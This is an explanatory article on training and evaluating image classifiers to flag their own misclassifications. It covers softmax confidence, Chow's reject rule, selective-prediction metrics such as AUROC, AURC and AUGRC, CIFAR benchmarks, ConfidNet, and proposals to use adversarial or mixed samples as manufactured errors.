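# Using generated samples to train classifiers to flag their own misclassifications

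## What does it mean for a classifier to flag its own mistakes?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples, and even good ones get some inputs wrong. In selective classification, the program may also decline to answer, so that a person or a slower procedure takes over. To decline on the inputs it would get wrong, it needs a confidence score, a number that is high for most of its correct predictions and low for most of its wrong ones. Real mistakes are scarce during training, so researchers have tried to make up for this with generated samples, which are training inputs made by an algorithm.

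Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tests a classifier that sorts brain scans into four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. On 1,000 test images, it made 34 mistakes. Alshamlan then applied a rule that withheld 18 predictions and marked them "unknown". Twelve of those 18 were wrong, so a doctor who reviewed the withheld scans could have caught about a third of the errors. The other 22 errors were among the 982 predictions that remained, giving an error rate of 2.24%, down from 3.4%.

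The exact figures may be too favorable, because Alshamlan has no record of which images were used to set the rule's thresholds and cannot rule out that they were the test images. But the example shows what to look for, which is a higher rate of mistakes among the withheld predictions than among the issued ones. Here the rate was about thirty times as high.

### From scores to a decision

For an input $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes one raw score per class, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

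$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j(x))}$$

Suppose the four raw scores for a scan are 2, 1, 0 and 0, with glioma first. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives class probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The network predicts glioma, and the largest probability, 0.61, is the maximum softmax score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as the baseline for detecting wrong predictions, and later methods are still expected to outperform it.

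A threshold turns the score into a decision. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the general rule, which is to issue the prediction if the confidence score $g(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and filter it out otherwise. The score $g$ need not be the maximum softmax score. Alshamlan's rule, for instance, withholds a prediction if the maximum softmax score is below 0.6 or if the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread, is above 1.0. The scan above would narrowly pass on the softmax score, but the rule would withhold its prediction because the entropy is about 1.05.

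Some systems use two thresholds, one for each kind of confident verdict, and refer the cases in between to a person. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a scheme in which software decides the mammograms it scores as clearly normal or clearly suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. On data from two screening sites not used in training, the software alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. The combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. A classifier that is weaker than a person overall can therefore still improve the joint result, provided its confidence scores identify the cases where it does better than the person. The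 simulation assumed that radiologists would always accept the software's confident verdicts, and the software's maker, Vara, paid for the study.

A later version of that software has since been used in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal and flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every examination. When at least one radiologist used the software, the readers found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal. That count excludes any cancers the readers also missed. Some of the study's authors work for Vara.

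### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, set the threshold by weighting errors, rejections and correct recognitions against one another. The rule that grew out of this work assumes an ideal classifier with access to the posterior probability $p(y \mid x)$, the true probability of each class $y$ given the input $x$.

Let a mistake cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection $c$, with $c$ below 0.5. If the classifier answers with the most probable class, its expected cost is the chance that this class is wrong, $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$. If it rejects, the cost is $c$ whatever the truth turns out to be. The cheaper choice is therefore to reject whenever

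$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \le 1 - c,$$

which is the form that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give for Chow's rule.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a doctor's review has a loss of 0.2, so $c = 0.2$ and the threshold is 0.8. If the top posterior for a scan is 0.61, answering has an expected loss of 0.39, so the classifier should pass the scan to the doctor for a loss of 0.2. If the top posterior is 0.9, the expected loss of answering is 0.1, so the classifier should answer. With these losses, the rule reduces the total loss in Alshamlan's results from 34 (34 mistakes) to 22 + 3.6 = 25.6 (22 mistakes and 18 reviews).

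Often nobody can name $c$, because a missed tumour and ten minutes of a doctor's time do not share a unit. A hospital may find it easier to fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, or to fix the share of cases it must answer and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both of these problems lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's: accept an input if its expected loss is below a threshold, reject it if above. (Ties may need a coin toss.)

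Their analysis applies to trained networks because it covers any fixed classifier, including a poor one. The quantity to threshold is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a given input. The score only has to rank inputs in the same order as this probability, not equal it, because a suitable threshold will then flag the same inputs.

### Why trained networks fall short of it

A softmax output is an estimate of the posterior probability, and nothing in the formula makes it a good one. Doubling the raw scores from the earlier example (2, 1, 0 and 0) raises the maximum softmax score from 0.61 to 0.85, but the predicted class, and therefore accuracy, stays the same. Training pushes the probability of the labelled class towards one, and a large network can get close to one on almost all of its training images, whether or not such certainty is warranted on new images.

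In practice, the estimates tend to be too high. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes modern networks as generally overconfident on their false predictions. The 2016 baseline paper lists the average probability that networks gave to their wrong answers to show that such probabilities are misleading in isolation.

Raising the threshold can correct for confidence that is inflated equally on all inputs, but it can't separate wrong predictions from correct ones when some of the wrong ones score just as high. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image that a network misclassifies as an adult because it contains a suit. Suits are strong evidence for the adult class in the training data, so the network can be expected to assign that class a high probability, and no threshold will separate this image from those of adults in suits.

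*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated posteriors contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds should help when a network consistently overestimates the probability of one class, but they cannot distinguish a correctly classified image from a misclassified one if both have the same predicted class and score. Distinguishing them requires changing the score itself, which researchers hope to do with generated samples.

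### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Jaeger and colleagues use an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. It is a convenient test case for four tasks that are all described with terms like "reliable confidence".

*Misclassification detection* concerns ordinary mistakes, where the input belongs to a known class but the classifier predicts the wrong one. For example, if the classifier labels a dark photograph of an ape "bear", its confidence score should be low.

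*Outlier detection* concerns inputs that belong to no known class, such as a photograph of a meerkat or a house number given to a classifier trained on two other classes. Neither class is right, but the two softmax probabilities still sum to one, so the larger is always at least 0.5.

*Adversarial detection* concerns inputs that somebody has tampered with. For example, an attacker takes a photograph of an ape that the classifier labels correctly and computes a small change to the pixels that flips the output to "bear". Formally, this is a mistake on a known class, like the dark photograph. But the attacker used an optimiser to find the change, and a detector could learn to recognise traces of tampering that natural photographs don't have.

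A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy across many inputs. For example, it should classify 80% of the photographs that receive a confidence of 0.8 correctly.

Doing well at one of these does not mean doing well at the others. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a picture "ape" even though its training data didn't include that breed of ape. An outlier detector may get credit for flagging the picture, but the flag is a false alarm for someone who wants to catch wrong predictions. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the usual outlier tests also give a method credit for not flagging familiar-looking inputs, even when the classifier gets them wrong.

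Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting misclassifications. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and outputs a score of 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which predictions to withhold. A classifier that outputs 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated if it makes many mistakes, but a threshold between the two values identifies every mistake. Franc and colleagues' result explains why, since rejection depends on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values.

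### Where generated samples enter

Generated samples come from three kinds of source. Attacks start from a real training image and alter it by optimisation until the classifier gets it wrong, which yields adversarial examples: certain failures whose true class is known. Generative models are networks that produce new images resembling a training set. Researchers can steer them towards the edge of the data, or towards the region between two classes, to obtain boundary samples. Mixing needs no second network. It blends two existing images $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ pixel by pixel,

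$$\check{x} = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{x},$$

with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that the algorithm draws at random.

The target paired with such a sample determines what the classifier learns from it. An *auxiliary detector* is a second model that learns to predict whether the main classifier is right. Its targets are "right" and "wrong", and the main classifier can stay unchanged.

The second use is to *lower the classifier's confidence* directly. The classes stay the same, but the sample gets a soft label, a target that spreads probability over several classes. For a picture that is neither clearly ape nor clearly bear, the target might be 0.5 for each. Outlier Exposure, a well-known method for outlier detection, does this with images of unrelated subjects and a target spread evenly over all the classes. Its images are collected, not generated, but many methods that generate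 samples use its training objective.

A *reject class* is an extra output for samples that the classifier should not accept. With it, the ape–bear classifier has three outputs, and such a sample gets the target 0, 0, 1. The target can also be split between classes. In *OpenMix*, Zhu and colleagues mix training images with outliers and divide the target in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% ape and 30% outlier has the target 0.7 for "ape" and 0.3 for "reject".

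In principle, any source of generated samples can be combined with any use. An adversarial example can serve as a "wrong" case for an auxiliary detector or as a member of a reject class, and there is no reason to expect the two uses to have the same effect on flagging ordinary mistakes.

Other work generates samples only to test a classifier, without changing its parameters. Jaeger and colleagues applied 15 types of image corruption at five strengths to see how well various confidence scores still performed. Alshamlan brightened, darkened and rotated ten scans to check whether the predicted labels stayed the same.

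Ordinary data augmentation is closer to this approach because it adds altered images to the training data. Alshamlan trained a classifier on scans with changed brightness and contrast and with small rotations. But each altered scan kept its original label, so the network learned to classify more images correctly, not to lower its score on doubtful ones. Augmentation can therefore reduce mistakes without making the remaining ones easier to flag.

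## How is the ability to flag mistakes measured?

Researchers test whether a new confidence score is better than the maximum softmax score by running the classifier on labelled inputs held out from training. For each prediction, they record the confidence and whether the prediction was right. They compute the usual metrics from these two values alone.

Most of these measures can be computed by hand for a set of five predictions. Suppose a classifier makes predictions with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the ones at 0.90 and 0.60 are wrong, so its accuracy is 60%.

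### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If $C$ is the set of correct predictions, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $g_i$ the confidence of prediction $i$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in W} \mathbb{1}[g_i > g_j],$$

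where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. (A tie counts as one half.)

Three correct and two wrong predictions make six pairs. The correct prediction at 0.95 ranks above both wrong ones, while those at 0.80 and 0.70 rank above the mistake at 0.60 but below the one at 0.90. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

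FPR95 describes a single threshold. Let $\tau_{95}$ be the threshold at which the classifier accepts 95% of its correct predictions. FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that also pass:

$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{j \in W} \mathbb{1}[g_j \ge \tau_{95}].$$

FPR95 needs a larger test set, because 95% of three correct predictions is not a whole number. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, by Zhu and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 0.901 and an FPR95 of 43.3% for the maximum softmax score of one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A score can therefore rank the correct prediction above the mistake in about nine pairs out of ten, yet still accept more than two fifths of the mistakes when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct predictions.

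### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve describes what happens as the threshold falls and the classifier answers more inputs. Sort the $N$ predictions from most to least confident, and let $e_{(i)}$ be 1 if the $i$-th is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the classifier accepts the first $k$, its coverage is $k/N$ and its risk is the error rate among them:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

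| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/5 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2/5 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | 3/5 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | 4/5 | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | 5/5 | 2 of 5 | 2/5 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the risks. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses the discrete form

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

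which gives (0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5)/5, or about 0.297. Lower is better.

Other papers compute the area differently. Jaeger and colleagues connect the points with straight lines and extend the curve to zero coverage, which gives about 0.257 on the same predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also uses straight lines, but starts at the first point and divides by the width of the remaining range, which gives about 0.321. These differences are very small with thousands of test inputs but could matter in a small medical study.

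Ties between scores can distort the measurement more. A softmax output very close to 1 may be stored as exactly 1, which erases the order among such predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of one large network's CIFAR-10 predictions at the standard 32-bit precision. The network's maximum softmax score had an AUROC of 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits. Rounding alone could therefore make a new score appear to beat the baseline by nine points.

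### Calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The usual procedure divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and sorts the predictions into them by confidence. For the predictions $B_m$ in bin $m$, it takes the gap between their accuracy and their average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

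$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

With a single bin for all five predictions, the average confidence is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.19. Subtracting 0.19 from every confidence gives scores of 0.76, 0.71, 0.61, 0.51 and 0.41, which average 0.60, so the gap becomes zero. This improves calibration but doesn't change the order of the predictions, so AUROC is still 4/6, AURC is still 0.297, and neither mistake is easier to flag.

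Using one bin is a simplification. With the 15 bins that *ShiftGuard* uses, each of the five predictions falls in its own bin, and the same subtraction raises ECE from 0.41 to about 0.45. An accuracy estimated from one prediction can only be 0 or 1, so ECE is not very meaningful unless the bins contain many predictions.

A common correction in practice is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen to improve the probabilities. It can swap the order of two inputs, because the maximum softmax score also depends on the scores of the other classes, but the effect tends to be small. Zhu and colleagues tried it on three networks and two datasets. Even when they chose the number on the test set, AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points (on a scale of 100), and when they chose it on separate validation data, AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in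 *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also conclude that a correction has to reorder predictions, not just rescale their scores, to improve selective classification much. These results don't show whether training for calibration helps, since training can change the order.

### How accuracy gets into the metrics

AURC depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes as well as on how it ranks them. If the confidence scores are random, the expected risk is the same at every coverage, so AURC equals the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out. A classifier with 5% errors and random confidence scores therefore has an AURC of about 0.05. If the five predictions above were ranked perfectly, with both mistakes at the bottom, the risks would be 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC would be 0.13. This is a worse score than 0.05, even though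 the ranking flags the mistakes perfectly and random scores cannot flag them at all.

That is reasonable if the goal is to have few wrong answers reach the user, but misleading if the question is whether a training method has taught the classifier to recognise its mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, which had first learned from a larger image collection. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's error rate was 1.2%, compared with 5.7% for the convolutional network, and its AURC was about a sixth as large. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.949 compared with 0.937.

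A different problem with AUROC is that it tests each classifier on its own mistakes. Suppose a new training method leaves all five confidences unchanged, but the classifier now also gets the input at 0.70 wrong. The two correct and three wrong predictions still form six pairs, and five are now in the right order. AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.83, although the classifier is worse on one input and better on none. The additional mistake has a fairly low confidence, so it is easy to detect and raises the average. AURC gets worse, rising from 0.297 to 0.387.

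This has affected published comparisons. ConfidNet, an auxiliary detector, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had a better (lower) AURC on both datasets, narrowly on CIFAR-10 and more clearly on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

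How fairly AUROC compares methods depends on how the generated samples are used in training. If they train an auxiliary detector and leave the main classifier unchanged, the detector and the maximum softmax score are evaluated on the same mistakes, so the comparison is fair. Soft labels and reject classes require training the classifier itself, which changes its mistakes, so a gain in AUROC means little unless accuracy is also reported.

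Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve with mistakes as the class to detect, where precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. This area goes up when mistakes are more common. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the same type of network scores 40 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 66 on the harder CIFAR-100, although its AUROC is lower there.

Several researchers have tried to remove the effect of accuracy from AURC. Excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would have. For the five predictions, this leaves 0.297 − 0.13 = 0.167. But E-AURC still depends on accuracy. With a large test set, random scores have an E-AURC of about 0.05 if the classifier gets 5% of its predictions wrong and about 0.31 if it gets 40% wrong. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a normalised version that also divides by the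 difference between the AURCs of a random and a perfect ranking. For the five predictions, this gives 0.167/0.27, or 0.62, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than chance.

### The critique of AURC

Jaeger and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the primary metric. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a group that included three of the same researchers, objected in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence.

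The reason is the division by $k$. A mistake at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to the risk at every coverage from $t$ onwards, so its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=t}^{N} \frac{1}{k}.$$

In the example, the mistake at rank 2 contributes 0.257 of the 0.297, and the one at rank 5 contributes 0.04. In a test set of 10,000, a mistake ranked first counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

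Traub and colleagues propose a generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the size of the whole test set, whereas the ordinary risk divides it by the number of accepted inputs. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, averages the generalised risk over all thresholds. For the five predictions, the generalised risks are 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and their plain average is 0.20. If the confidence of one randomly chosen prediction is used as the threshold, AUGRC is the chance that another randomly chosen prediction is wrong and accepted.

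The paper also derives a formula that connects AUGRC with AUROC and accuracy, $a$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\, a (1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2.$$

In this example, the formula gives 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, while a plain average over the five thresholds gives 0.20. They differ because the formula describes a continuous curve. A plain average over $N$ thresholds is higher by $(1-a)/2N$, which is 0.04 for five predictions and negligible for 10,000.

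Moving the two mistakes from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.70 leaves accuracy at 60% and four of the six pairs in the right order. AUGRC stays at 0.20, but AURC improves from 0.297 to 0.247 because neither mistake is near the top of the ranking any more.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 in which the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC. The other method made 446 mistakes, and a few with very high confidence were enough to reverse the order. These few images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC penalised the method partly for errors in the dataset. When the researchers ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of them.

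A changed ranking doesn't by itself prove that the new ranking is better. Someone who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of predictions has good reason to care about mistakes among them, and may prefer the risk at that coverage to either average. But a metric that can get worse when accuracy and ranking both improve is hard to defend for comparing training methods in general.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, points out a limit of AUGRC. When two confidence scores are compared on the same predictions, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC and can't serve as an independent check on it. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs, and its formula then determines how much AUROC must rise to offset a drop in accuracy. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC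 of 0.006. If training with generated samples lowers its accuracy to 94%, AUROC has to rise to about 0.926 to keep AUGRC the same.

All of these metrics normally count every mistake equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each test question its own penalty for a wrong answer and proposes UtilityAUC, which averages the resulting gains and losses as a language model answers more and more questions. Two models that make the same number of mistakes in the same positions can then receive different scores if one model's mistakes are more harmful. The penalties come mainly from comparisons made by language models, with humans checking a selection, so they are less certain than a count of errors. AUGRC could also accommodate unequal penalties, since its definition allows measures of error other than right or wrong, but Lei and colleagues note that the paper introducing it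 tested it only within selective classification.

### The usual test sets

Most of the research on image classifiers uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Zhu and colleagues' results for the maximum softmax score give an idea of the normal range:

| Test set and network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 |
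|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.3% | 0.901 | 43.3% | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.9% | 0.931 | 30.2% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.3% | 0.849 | 65.7% | 89 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.8% | 0.885 | 56.6% | 47 |

A classifier with 94.3% accuracy on 10,000 images makes 570 mistakes, so one percentage point of FPR95 corresponds to about six images. More accurate classifiers leave fewer mistakes to measure with, and small differences between methods on CIFAR-10 are somewhat suspect unless they persist over several training runs.

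ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes and more than 1.2 million photographs, which are larger than the CIFAR images. Training on it also takes much more computation, and many methods have results only on the CIFAR sets.

The corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 750,000 images each, one for every combination of test image, type of damage (such as blur or noise) and strength. The damage doesn't change the correct class, so all the metrics above still apply. However, accuracy falls as the damage increases, which by itself makes AURC worse.

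For a network trained on CIFAR-10, common outlier sets are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, whose subjects are closer to the training data. Outlier studies also report AUROC and FPR95, but they use them to measure how well a score separates known-class inputs from outliers, rather than correct predictions from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues count every outlier as a mistake so that one metric can cover both outliers and ordinary mistakes. They leave misclassified known-class images out of the outlier test, so accepting them does not affect a score's result.

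## Why are a classifier's own training errors not enough?

The most direct way to train an auxiliary detector is to run the classifier on its own training images and mark each prediction "right" or "wrong". This takes little extra work because the images already have labels. But a network that fits its training set well makes very few errors on it, so the detector gets very few "wrong" examples.

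A classifier with 99.9% accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 makes only 50 errors there. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, so at least 40 of them never appear among those errors. A detector that marks every prediction "right" would be correct on 99.9% of the training images. By contrast, the classifier in the earlier example made 570 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test set.

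The 50 errors may also differ from test mistakes. The network got these images wrong even after training on their labels many times, whereas test mistakes occur on images it never trained on.

### ConfidNet

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed ConfidNet, an auxiliary detector that learns from a graded target instead of the labels "right" and "wrong". They freeze the parameters of a trained classifier so that its predictions stay the same. For each training image $x$ with true class $y$, the target is $p_y(x)$, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

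The classifier predicts glioma for the brain scan with class probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the scan shows a glioma, the target is 0.61, the same as the maximum softmax score. If it shows a meningioma, the target is 0.22, but the maximum softmax score is still 0.61.

A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is right, because no other class can have more. A value below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, guarantees that the prediction is wrong, because some other class must have more than $1/K$. Between these values, the prediction could be right or wrong. With four classes and 0.4 on the true class, it is right if the others have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and wrong if they have 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions overlap very little in practice.

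Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability. It takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, passes them through five more layers and outputs a number $\hat{c}(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference from the target:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \hat{c}(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i) \right)^2.$$

In a second stage, the researchers copy the classifier's feature-extracting layers and adjust the copy for ConfidNet, while the original layers still make the predictions.

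A squared loss is smallest when the output equals the average target. Suppose many training scans have almost the same features and the class probabilities above, and 60% of them are gliomas and 40% are meningiomas. The best output is then 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.45. If 95% are gliomas, it is about 0.59. ConfidNet's output is therefore lower where the classifier makes more mistakes. But if the classifier gets every training image right, the target equals the maximum softmax score on all of them, and ConfidNet can only learn to copy the score it is meant to improve on.

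The classifiers in the experiments had not fitted their training sets that closely. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy was 95.6%, which leaves about 2,000 training errors. ConfidNet raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.857 to 0.863 and lowered FPR95 from 67.9% to 63.0%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 and FPR95 fell from 47.5% to 44.9%. The comparison with the maximum softmax score is fair because the classifier is frozen, but the gains are modest.

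The graded target did better than plain "right" and "wrong" marks. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for mistakes was 49.9 (out of 100) with the graded target and 48.0 with the marks. Corbière and colleagues suspect the graded target helps because it carries more information per image when errors are few. That may be part of the reason, but the advantage was almost as large on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel and errors are plentiful.

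### Training on held-out images

A natural remedy is to train the detector on images the classifier has not seen, where the classifier is less accurate. Corbière and colleagues tried this by holding out 10% of the data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for mistakes, where higher is better. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Test set and network | Maximum softmax score | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
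|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

Held-out images gave worse results on five of the six, and on the first three ConfidNet did slightly worse than the maximum softmax score. The MNIST networks were more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out images. When the two accuracies are similar, a tenth of the images contains only about a tenth of the errors.

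CIFAR-100 is the exception because the classifier was only 66.0% accurate on held-out images. If the held-out tenth was 5,000 images, it contained about 1,700 errors, compared with about 2,000 among the other 45,000. The held-out errors gave a result 0.17 points better despite being fewer, possibly because they were more like test mistakes, but the difference is too small to establish that.

Holding out more images would yield more errors but leave fewer images for training, making the classifier less accurate. Holding out each tenth of the images in turn would avoid that loss, but the errors would come from ten different classifiers, none trained on the full set. Zhu and colleagues warn that ConfidNet and later auxiliary detectors, including one by Qu and colleagues that constructs virtual training and test sets, may fail when training accuracy is high.

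### Keeping errors in the training set

Instead of looking for errors elsewhere, one can make the training images harder. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, did this for a network that learns its classes and its confidence together. The network has an extra output $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, a low $c$ moves the class probabilities towards the correct answer, at a price. The adjusted probability of the true class and the loss are

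$$p'_y = c\,p_y + (1 - c), \qquad L = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.22. With $c = 1$, this probability is not adjusted, and the loss is 1.51. With $c = 0.5$, the adjusted probability is 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49 + 0.69 = 1.19. If the network instead gives the true class a probability of 0.99, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.70. The network can therefore reduce its total loss by outputting a low $c$ on images that it is likely to misclassify.

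Learning confidence from training errors stops working when the classifier gets every training image right. DeVries and Taylor observed that the network then begins to give low confidence to images that should be easy to classify. A likely reason is that their procedure lowers $\lambda$ whenever the total penalty for low confidence falls short of a fixed budget. Low confidence then adds less and less to the loss, until the network assigns it to some images even if it misclassifies none.

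They addressed this with aggressive data augmentation, cropping and flipping the images at random and using Cutout, which masks a random region of each image. These changes keep the label but make the image harder to classify, so the classifier still makes some errors at the end of training. They suggest that stopping training early may also help. They evaluated the method mainly on detecting outliers, so their results provide little evidence of how well a network can learn from these remaining errors to flag ordinary mistakes.

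### The proposal to manufacture errors

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) returned to the problem and treated it as data imbalance. In preliminary experiments, he gave misclassified images more weight in ConfidNet's loss, but the results did not improve. Extra weight increases the influence of the same few errors but doesn't add new kinds of errors.

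He therefore proposed generating errors, which the ConfidNet paper had already listed as future work. Adversarial attacks could be one source. If an attack succeeded on half of the 49,950 correctly classified images in the CIFAR-10 example, it would produce almost 25,000 errors with known labels, about 500 times the original number. Training on genuine and adversarial images together would make the numbers of errors and correct predictions more even.

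The other source would be mixed images. Mixup blends two images, CutMix pastes a patch of one into another, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. Corbière expected such samples to give ConfidNet a wider range of true-class probabilities to learn from. He did not specify the target for a blend of an ape and a bear, which has no single true class, and he reported no experiment testing the proposal.

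Both ideas depend on an assumption, which is that manufactured errors resemble the mistakes the classifier will make in use. Let $q(x)$ be the density of manufactured errors, $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ that of real mistakes and $p_{\text{right}}(x)$ that of correctly classified inputs. With unlimited data, a detector that learns to separate manufactured errors from correct predictions will rank inputs by the first of these ratios, but the best ranking for catching real mistakes uses the second:

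$$\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{right}}(x)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)}{p_{\text{right}}(x)}.$$

The manufactured errors can differ from real ones as long as the two ratios rank inputs in roughly the same order. If all the manufactured errors contain faint adversarial noise, the first ratio is high wherever that noise is present. A dark photograph of an ape that the classifier mislabels "bear" lacks that noise, so the detector may rank the prediction among the safest.

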